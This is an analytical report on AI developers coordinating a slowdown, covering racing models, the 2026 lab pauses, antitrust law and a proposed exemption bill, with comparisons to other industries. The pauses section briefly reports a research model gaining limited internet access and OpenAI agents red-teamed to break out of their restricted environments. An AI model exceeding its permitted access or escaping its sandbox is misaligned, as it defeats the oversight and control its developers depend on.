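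A company's willingness to be careful also depends on how far it trusts its rivals. Askell and colleagues compare its expected result from being careful with its expected result from cutting corners, given the probability that a rival will be careful. Suppose there are two companies and each ends at:

- −2 if both are careful,
- −12 if it is careful alone,
- −8 if neither is careful, and
- +2 if it cuts corners while the other is careful.

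With these numbers from the ten-store example, cutting corners is better by 4 however much the company trusts its rival. If fines or angry customers turned the +2 for cutting corners while the rival is careful into −7, being careful would become the better choice once the company was more than 44 percent sure that its rival would be careful too. A company would need less trust if being careful alone hurt it less, if it gained more when both were careful, or if it lost more when neither was.

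### Putting numbers on the loss to rivals

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs developing AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and a lab that develops this AI earlier is more likely to win it.

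If three labs arrive together, each has a 33 percent chance of winning the prize. By Gan's formula, a lab that arrives a year after two level rivals has a 17 percent chance, and its expected payoff falls by about a quarter. It loses another 3 percent by waiting a year for its money. If all three labs arrive a year late, each loses only the 3 percent. In this model, a joint commitment would remove nearly 90 percent of the cost of a year's delay, before counting any gain in safety.

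The result depends heavily on how much an early arrival matters. Gan did not measure this, but set it at the level that makes racing labs in the model spend half their computing power on research. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers in the meantime. Delaying a better AI model would reduce those earnings, but moving chips from research to serving customers would increase them, so the omission could bias the result in either direction.

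Labs in the model go too fast partly because they are competing for the prize and partly because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, they would take 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all kept to the pace that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance.

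Ending the competition achieves 91 percent of the reduction. But if the labs already took full account of the danger they pose to one another, they would race more slowly and the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. Ending the competition would then account for only 39 percent of the reduction.

An agreement only to devote more computing power to safety would leave each lab with as much to gain from speed as before. If all three labs devoted 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent, because they would also put more computing power into research. If they kept to a common pace as well, the chance would be about 4 percent.

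### Slowing down without an agreement

Some rivals might slow down without promising each other anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms, each of which earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

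If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep to a safe pace, and permanent racing is not stable because a firm would rather slow down alone than keep racing. At intermediate levels, either racing or a safe pace can last. A joint promise would probably be most useful there, since it could move the firms from racing to a safe pace, and neither would then gain by going back to racing.

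*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where firms choose when to stop. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does, which makes it an assurance game. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the other to stop first.

### When safety attracts customers

A careful developer might also gain customers. Askell and colleagues point out that customers who can tell how safe a product is will often pay more for a safer one, and that an unsafe release can bring lawsuits, new regulation and a bad reputation. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't keep cutting safety to beat one another, most likely because regulators, courts and customers penalize their failures.

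These incentives are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily inspect a complex model, and many of the people it could harm aren't its customers. A catastrophe might also cost more than any company could pay. An office manager has good reason to pay extra for an AI agent that won't delete his files, but less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

Where customers do reward safety, a joint commitment could make conceding less attractive. The first developer to adopt a safeguard can advertise it, but it loses that advantage if its rivals adopt the same one on the same day. That advantage may be part of why Anthropic was willing to admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. A delay would be harder to advertise, since customers would wait longer for a better model.

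### Firms that stay outside

In the ten-store example, a store that concedes loses only the 2 units of shared loss if all nine rivals also concede. If three of the nine never join, it also loses a third of the 10 units of trade it would lose by conceding alone, for a total of 5.3 units. The deal is then worth making only if the pressure it ends costs the store more than that. Each of the three outsiders gains about 7.8 units of trade, less whatever a boycott costs it.

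For AI, it matters which firms join an agreement as well as how many, because customers find some models better substitutes than others. Suppose some customers would leave a developer that slowed alone, and 20 percent of them would choose a firm outside the agreement. The developer's cost under the agreement is then 4, in the same units. If 60 percent would, the cost is 8, as much as the whole boycott cost each store.

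Meta has reasons to stay out of a joint commitment. Zuckerberg thinks each company can make its own technology safe, so he would expect a coordinated slowdown to bring Meta costs and few benefits. The Greensboro restaurants that nobody was boycotting were in a similar position. Meta could also win customers from the four developers if they slowed down and it didn't.

Outsiders would not necessarily speed up. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows slightly, the other two also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps no matter who wins. If it is worth less, they speed up. Even when rivals slow, they only partly match the first lab's slowdown, so one lab slowing alone reduces the danger much less than a rule that binds all three.

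Firms that are behind may be the hardest to recruit, because if everyone has to stop where they are, they lose their chance to overtake the leader. When Fudenberg and Koh describe how rivals could keep to a safe pace, the leader eventually pauses but the follower keeps racing until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a related result from a simple game with human players, recruited mainly in South Africa and Poland. The players had no company to lose, but a real developer in second place might be similarly tempted to develop unsafely.

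Chinese commentators raised this objection to Amodei's September essay. The essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The state-backed *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). The state-owned *China Daily* compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

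But the Chinese government shares some of Amodei's concerns. In an updated safety framework published on September 14, the day of the *China Daily* editorial, a Chinese standards body warned of a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and said that AI might develop faster than people could control. The editorial said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Chinese developers might therefore consider a slowdown on other terms, but they have little reason to join one meant to keep them behind.

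Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a further difficulty. Their developers can't recall copies already downloaded, and many companies can offer the same model to customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users are already moving from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and a low-cost setting of Kimi K3, both Chinese. These users have so far chosen on price, but the Chinese models could also catch up in quality during a long slowdown by American developers.

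Openness would have the opposite effect if every lab published all its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the common pace even without an agreement. In practice, releases come late and labs keep much of their research private, so some of the race would remain.

In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei accepts that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. If that lead were six months, a six-month pause would use all of it, and an American developer's customers could then find a Chinese model as capable as the one they were paying for.

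### What the pauses of 2026 can tell us

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work alone in 2026.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a coming model could be dangerous in cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
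| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | To slow its own pace |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new model in research on the next one's capabilities | 14 days per model | To slow its own pace |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. When OpenAI announced the summer pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller runs continued. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The September pause ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

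OpenAI survived both pauses, but that is weak evidence that a developer can stop alone without serious harm to its business. The pauses affected training and internal research, while customers could keep using the models OpenAI had already released. Customers would notice the delay only when the next model arrived late, so revenue during those weeks can't show how much the pauses hurt OpenAI, especially in a fast-growing market. A competitor's release in the same weeks can't show this either, since the competitor would have trained that model earlier.

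OpenAI also needed to repair its security. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Another breach could have set the company back by more than 11 days of training. Desegregating alone gave the merchants no comparable safety benefit.

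The timing may also have helped. The September pause began about a week after the heads of three rival developers publicly supported a slower pace, so OpenAI could expect more sympathy than a year earlier. But it did not expect other developers to stop. At the August announcement, Pachocki told reporters that he felt great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

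Anthropic's delay is a better test because the company chose it as a way to slow down. But like the Woolworth's manager in Corpus Christi, Anthropic probably went first because it expected to lose little. The delay is also short. If it made a lab arrive six weeks after two otherwise equal rivals, the lab's chance of winning the prize in Gan's model would fall from 33 to 31 percent. A year's delay would reduce it to 17 percent. The full effect on Anthropic's revenue won't be visible until after the model's release.

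### How the developers differ from the merchants

A Southern merchant competed mainly with stores and eating places that downtown shoppers could easily reach, so an organizer could list most of them. Galveston's list left out the restaurants, which were apparently poor substitutes for a lunch counter. An AI developer's customers can switch within minutes to a company on another continent. A joint commitment among American developers therefore protects its members from losing customers only if other developers' models are also poor substitutes.

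The merchants' conduct was also easier to observe than an AI developer's. Anyone could see who was sitting at a lunch counter, whereas a developer can train a model for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer it takes rivals to see a firm's progress, the harder it is to sustain a safe pace.

Desegregation was meant to be permanent, and any loss of trade usually faded within about a year as customers got used to it. A slowdown is useful only if it continues, and each extra month postpones more revenue. Developers may find a slowdown easier to agree to because they can end it, but this also means each has to keep wondering when the others will end theirs.

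Protesters put far more pressure on the merchants than on AI developers, because boycotts took away customers, which petitions and hunger strikes don't do. The greater threat to developers is political. Berkowitz mentions unpopular data centers, legislators who see a chance to win votes by cracking down, and Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Some executives may find that threat serious enough to justify a joint slowdown, but it is less immediate than the merchants' loss of customers.

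Developers have a reason to slow down that the merchants lacked, since a catastrophe could destroy their own businesses. In Gan's model, once arriving early no longer helps the labs win the prize, this fear is enough to slow them without any protest. But the labs in the model all know that the danger is large. An executive who thinks the danger is small would mainly see what the company would lose by waiting.

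Finally, a lead in AI may grow, whereas the Walgreen's in Huntsville that gained customers by staying segregated lost them the next year. In Gan's model, AI speeds up AI research, so a lab at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish. A rival with a three-month lead would finish when the lab behind it was only halfway.

Slowing down sets a developer back less than this suggests, because computing power keeps growing. In the model, a lab that halves the share it spends on research finishes in 22 months instead of 18. Askell and colleagues add that late entrants can learn from the leader's work. They also suggest that AI may be a race with no finish, in which companies compete to stay ahead, though such races tend to end with one company dominating. If a lead does compound, a joint commitment protects a developer from a much larger loss, but a firm that stays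 outside or cheats could also gain much more.

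## Would an agreement among AI developers to slow down break antitrust law?

A joint agreement would let developers slow down without losing customers to rivals, but antitrust law exists largely to keep such losses possible. If Anthropic releases a model late, OpenAI is supposed to win some of Anthropic's customers, because the threat of losing customers pushes both companies to work faster and charge less. A formal agreement to slow down would therefore carry a serious legal risk in the United States. Looser arrangements carry less risk, but they also give each developer less assurance that the others will slow down.

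Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the law as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Anyone suing developers over a pause would have to prove that the developers had agreed to it and that their agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

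### What counts as an agreement

Firms can make an illegal agreement through a shared understanding, without signing anything. But a company that pauses on its own hasn't made an agreement, and rivals may watch one another and independently decide to pause too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting that the firms agreed, not just that they behaved similarly.

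It is less clear when public statements amount to an agreement. In 1939 the Supreme Court found an agreement among film distributors who had each received the same letter proposing common terms, knew the others had received it, and followed the proposal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can also challenge an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose executives had signaled on a public call with investors that the company would end a price war if its only competitor did too.

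Anthropic's June statement that it expected to pause if others verifiably did has the same form. An enforcer would have a weaker case against Anthropic because the statement was a forecast and concerned safety rather than prices, but a cautious lawyer would still notice the resemblance.

In its charter, OpenAI promises that in some circumstances it will stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly start assisting the other project without its consent. Keeping the promise would therefore probably involve an agreement between competitors to develop fewer products.

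### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements among competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without hearing their justification. Under the rule of reason, it weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) sets out three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
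2. The defendants show that it also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit.

Courts judge most antitrust cases by the rule of reason, but they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se. A pacing agreement looks like an agreement to limit output. If the big carmakers agreed to release no new cars for a year, customers would have less to choose from and each company would face less pressure to compete. The same would be true if AI developers agreed to delay their models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to limit competition.

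Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges had jointly limited how many of their football games could appear on television. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason because colleges can't play football at all without agreeing on some rules, though it still struck down the television plan. Felstead notes that courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to a kind of agreement they have rarely seen. Developers could more easily argue that a slowdown agreement is unfamiliar than that their product requires one, since they already sell AI models without having agreed on a pace.

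### Can developers argue that competition is dangerous?

The National Society of Professional Engineers once prohibited its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do worse work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, and a court could not decide otherwise for one profession.

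Developers who say that racing makes them cut back on testing are making much the same argument. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient with them because the dangers of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the developers. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The clearest difference is scale, and a judge would have to decide whether that changes the legal principle.

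Developers could instead argue that preventing a catastrophe protects output. If the labs in Gan's model kept to the best common pace rather than racing, customers would wait more than four years longer, but their chance of getting the product without a catastrophe would rise from 25 to 94 percent. Developers would avoid the engineers' mistake by defending the slowdown as a way to supply more in the long run.

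However, the argument depends on the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If racing carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and the slower pace a 1 percent chance, customers would wait the same four years to improve their chances of avoiding one from 95 to 99 percent. A judge would have to choose between forecasts on which experts widely disagree. The developers would also have to explain why they could not reduce the danger in a less restrictive way, for example by each testing its own models more thoroughly.

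Another possible defense is that the pause is an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that supports a legitimate joint project. In a 1985 case that Felstead cites, *Polk Bros. v. Forest City*, two retailers planned a building together and agreed not to sell each other's main products there. A federal appeals court refused to hold the promise illegal per se, because it helped make the shared store possible.

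Suppose three developers set up a joint laboratory to test whether their models can help people make pathogens, and each promises not to release a model until the laboratory has finished testing it. They could defend the delay as part of the testing. A six-month halt to all training would be much harder to defend, because the laboratory wouldn't need it. If they agreed only to pause, there would be no joint project for the pause to support.

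### Exposure by design

Felstead grades the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause by legal risk. The table uses his grades, adds a row for parallel pauses, and shows what each kind of pause would do for the developers.

| Design | Have the developers agreed? | Exposure under Section 1 | Loss to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses alone | No | Little | Remains |
| Several pause in parallel after public statements | Open to dispute | Depends on the evidence of an agreement | Falls if the others really pause |
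| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Probably | Considerable, but with an argument for the rule of reason | Falls if all of them obey the auditor |
| All sign a pausing pact | Yes | Highest, with a risk of per se condemnation | Falls if all of them keep the pact |
| A statute requires the pause | No | None for obeying it | Falls if the law covers every serious rival |

Under the auditor's contracts, each developer promises the auditor, not the other developers, that it will pause when a competitor's model fails the tests. Felstead thinks this arrangement may work like a joint restriction, because one firm's failed test would limit another firm's output. A court could also infer an agreement among the developers if each had signed knowing that its rivals would sign the same terms.

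Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. The developers might also present the auditor as a body that sets technical standards, since a federal statute already guarantees the rule of reason for much of that work. Either argument would be stronger if the auditor didn't depend on one developer for its income. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If Accenture also decided when Anthropic's competitors had to stop work, a plaintiff would point to those payments.

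### Why a credible pact is easy to prove

Felstead mainly argues that the features that would make a pause hold would also prove that an agreement exists. Suppose four developers sign a document promising to keep their training runs below a stated size from March 1. An inspector reports to all four each month, and if one exceeds the limit, the other three may do so too.

A plaintiff would have very strong evidence. The document names the participants and sets the limit on output. The inspector's reports show that each company monitored the others' compliance, and the release clause shows how they would punish a company that cheated. The participation threshold is also incriminating, because courts often infer an agreement when a firm does something that would have made no business sense alone. A developer that will pause only if three others do has said in writing that pausing alone makes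 no sense.

Vagueness makes a promise legally safer but less useful. Anthropic's June statement leaves so many terms open that no rival could rely on it and no plaintiff could easily call it a contract. A general counsel would probably prefer to keep those terms open. Felstead observes that the general counsel's immediate concern is years of litigation, in which private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause.

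### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for these services. They claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

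The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within hours of its publication on September 12. They also rely on the July 2026 statement about the pressure not to slow down alone, Tom's Hardware reports. They repeat the Supreme Court's answer to the engineers, writing that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

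The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Nick Rowley, their lead attorney, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility for its own products with joint restraint. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This is a small concession, because companies may generally lobby the government together, even for a law that limits competition.

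None of the four companies immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment, though Altman had said OpenAI could begin its safety work without an exemption.

The essay looks like an invitation, and three rivals publicly accepted it the same day, but it is hard to say what they accepted. None of them promised to slow by a particular amount or from a particular date, and Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would first need government support. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because individual employees signed it and it asked only for government help. The plaintiffs might do better with a remark by Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. This shows that the companies had a chance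 to agree on a pace, though not that they did.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement caused any delay, though OpenAI had its own reasons for pausing and its summer pause came before the essay. They would then have to estimate how much a subscriber lost by getting a better model a few weeks late. These are serious obstacles, but the suit has already confirmed Felstead's warning that private plaintiffs may sue regardless of what federal officials think.

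### Do developers need an exemption?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In his view, such companies were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him comparing the combination to "moat-digging".

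Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argued that existing law covers dangerous or defective products and that AI is not exempt. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

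Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, was more welcoming. He said on September 17 that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

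Smaller competitors are suspicious too. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. *The “Safety” Cartel*, on the blog aicentral, warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

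These objections are stronger against some proposals than others. If only the leading developers agree to slow down, newcomers get a chance to catch up. The leaders would be protected only if they also won rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow, which is the combination Ferguson described. Kanter is probably right that developers are already allowed to test one another's models and exchange warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But that doesn't settle whether developers may agree on a pace, and Mondaq's article notes that a coordinated slowdown is much closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

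### Letters, guidance and the research act

Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Woodward's offer of a meeting suggests he would consider a request. But the process often takes months, and a favorable letter would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

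The agencies could also publish general guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees his dissent as a sign that he might support new guidelines. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked in its reply for guidance on AI safety and security. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had issued no replacement by July.

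A narrower model is the agencies' 2014 declaration that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering updating it to cover AI. An update could reassure a developer that wants to warn its rivals about a flaw in their models. It would offer less reassurance to developers that want to agree on a slowdown, because the 2014 statement covers information such as the signs of an attack, not decisions about what to sell or when.

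The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives firmer protection by guaranteeing that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies can also limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses rather than three times that amount. Joint safety tests would probably qualify, but a joint delay of releases probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

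### A bill that would allow coordinated delays

In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced a bill that goes further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI from antitrust law if their only purpose is to reduce certain security risks. These include help with making biological weapons, the loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to such dangers.

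Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and describe the risk and the limits they planned, but they would not have to wait for its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

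Schnabel and Crane, whose Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors, make the case for the bill in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They describe companies that want the government to examine their new models for longer than the 30 days in a recent executive order. Each company might fear falling behind if it offered 90 days alone, but be willing to do so if its rivals did too. The bill would let the companies make this small joint settlement.

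Another example concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. If several American companies have comparable models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one. A company that limits access to its model therefore achieves little unless the others do the same.

Supporters also expect the bill to remove an excuse. In a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Protesters could use the same argument against an executive who says he won't pause because of antitrust law.

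The bill might protect developers less than its supporters hope. It allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of an agreement to serve any purpose other than safety, but a joint delay also keeps each developer from losing customers and lets it put off spending on the next model. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage, and a plaintiff would quote him. A company might have to defend itself for years before a court accepted that safety had been its exclusive purpose.

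Critics could reasonably object that the notices would be secret, so customers might not learn why a model was late. The bill's statement that it doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets also applies only to its section on sharing information, so a court would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test to catch a delay used to divide a market.

### Official approval and binding laws

If Amodei's narrow waiver were only a promise by officials not to prosecute, private plaintiffs could still sue, and the officials' informal approval would be a poor defense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices said that federal officials had known about their program and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Congress would have to pass an exemption to protect developers from private suits.

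A statute that required every frontier developer to pause at a stated level of danger would avoid the antitrust problem. A developer that obeys a law has not conspired with its competitors, so the statute could include the precise limits, inspections and penalties that would be incriminating in a private pact. It could also bind a holdout such as Meta. But Congress would have to agree on the limits, and badly designed ones could keep new companies out of the market, as Ferguson fears. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

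### Europe and Britain

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on technical development as an example. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. British law has a similar prohibition and similar conditions. Regulators in both places can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

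The last condition is hard for a pacing agreement to meet, because as more developers join, the agreement better protects each of them from losing customers but leaves less competition. The European rules that favor joint research would probably not help, because one benefit they list is the quicker launch of new products.

Britain's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements is a more encouraging precedent. When competitors cooperate to fight climate change, the regulator is willing to count the benefits to all British consumers, including those who never buy the product. Developers could ask the regulator to treat catastrophic risks the same way, but the guidance doesn't cover them.

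### What the merchants agreed to do

Galveston's nine store managers wrote down the names of their stores, the date and the terms of their agreement, and gave everyone involved a copy. Such a document would alarm a lawyer for an AI developer. But the managers had agreed to serve people they used to turn away, so their stores would offer more to the public. The earlier understanding among San Antonio's managers not to serve Black customers was closer to what antitrust law condemns, because competitors had jointly refused to deal with part of the public.

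The government also had little reason to attack the settlements. In 1963 the attorney general, whose department enforces the Sherman Act, asked a retail trade association to find out how far its members had desegregated. AI developers can make agreements that give the public more, such as joint safety tests, and officials from both parties say existing law can allow them. But an agreement to slow down would make paying customers wait longer for better models, and four of those customers have already gone to court.

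## What happened when other industries agreed to concede together?

Firms in other industries have also agreed to make a costly concession together, and several faced the same objection that AI developers face now. Dutch supermarkets agreed to stop selling the cheapest chicken, and American carmakers agreed to install pollution controls on the same date. American egg producers agreed to give hens more room, banks agreed to cut the emissions they finance, and clothing brands agreed to make factories in Bangladesh safer. Because these five cases were chosen, they can show what may happen to a joint concession but not how often each outcome occurs.

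### Dutch supermarkets and better-kept chickens

In early 2013 the trade body for Dutch supermarkets announced that by 2020 its members would replace ordinary chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow". Farmers and slaughterhouses had spent months working out the standard with the supermarkets, according to Poultry World's *Chicken of Tomorrow is here today* (2017). The birds would grow about 50 grams a day instead of 66, with 19 to a square meter instead of 21. They would also get straw bales to peck at and fewer antibiotics.

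The supermarkets faced the same problem as the merchants. According to *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018), a chain that changed alone risked losing customers who shopped on price, but if it changed together with other chains, they risked breaking competition law.

In January 2015 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) objected to the agreement. Supermarkets sold 95 percent of the country's fresh chicken, so shoppers would have had almost nowhere to buy ordinary chicken. ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* argues that removing it from the shelves "goes too far". Dutch and European law would have allowed the agreement if consumers gained more than they lost, so ACM asked 1,603 people to choose between chickens with different prices and living conditions. From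 their choices, it estimated that they would pay 68 cents more per kilo for the better treatment and 14 cents for the environmental measures. The total of 82 cents was well below ACM's estimate of the extra cost, €1.46.

The survey is an unreliable basis for such a precise comparison. It estimated that people would pay €11.99 more per kilo for chicken with one star from the Better Life label, a stricter standard that gives the birds a covered outdoor area. Yet starred chicken cost less than €12 in total, and ordinary chicken about €6, according to Resource's *Ban on cut price chicken may lead to successful food transition* (2021). If people had meant what they told ACM, most would already have been buying starred chicken, but in July 2017 it made up only 20 percent of the chicken sold at Albert Heijn, the largest chain. A poultry economist quoted in Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip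 van Morgen* also doubted that consumers knew enough to judge the birds' welfare.

A survey for an environmental group asked a different question and found that 65 percent of the Dutch supported the agreement, as NL Times' *Survey* (2015) reports. People can want every supermarket to drop cheap chicken and still buy it while it is on the shelf without contradicting themselves, because one shopper's choice makes almost no difference to the birds.

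ACM also rejected the argument that no chain would dare to go first, noting that supermarkets had sold chicken raised in better conditions for years. But Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* points out that those were niche products for people who cared less about price. A chain that replaced its cheapest chicken would be taking a much bigger risk.

The supermarkets dropped the agreement and then largely did what it had called for. Albert Heijn had switched to its own slower-growing chicken in May 2014, and its competitor Jumbo followed that October with a stricter standard. By July 2017 every Dutch chain had its own version. ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* (2020) finds that virtually all the chicken on sale came from birds kept in better conditions than the joint plan required. ACM concluded that competition can raise standards without an agreement.

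That conclusion is only partly convincing. Albert Heijn and Jumbo both moved before the ruling, when the whole industry had publicly promised to switch by 2020. Each could expect its rivals to follow, and farmers already had a standard to work to. Wakker Dier, an animal-rights group, was also shaming chains that sold what it called "bloated chicken". Once the two largest chains had stopped selling it, the group announced that it would target the smaller ones that hadn't, much as protesters could picket the stores still holding out. The plan may therefore have helped supermarkets change separately, even though they never carried it out together.

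Most Dutch chickens were unaffected, because farmers export so many. In 2020, 65 percent of their broilers were still fast-growing birds, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Five questions about chicken meat in supermarkets*.

### American carmakers and the common date

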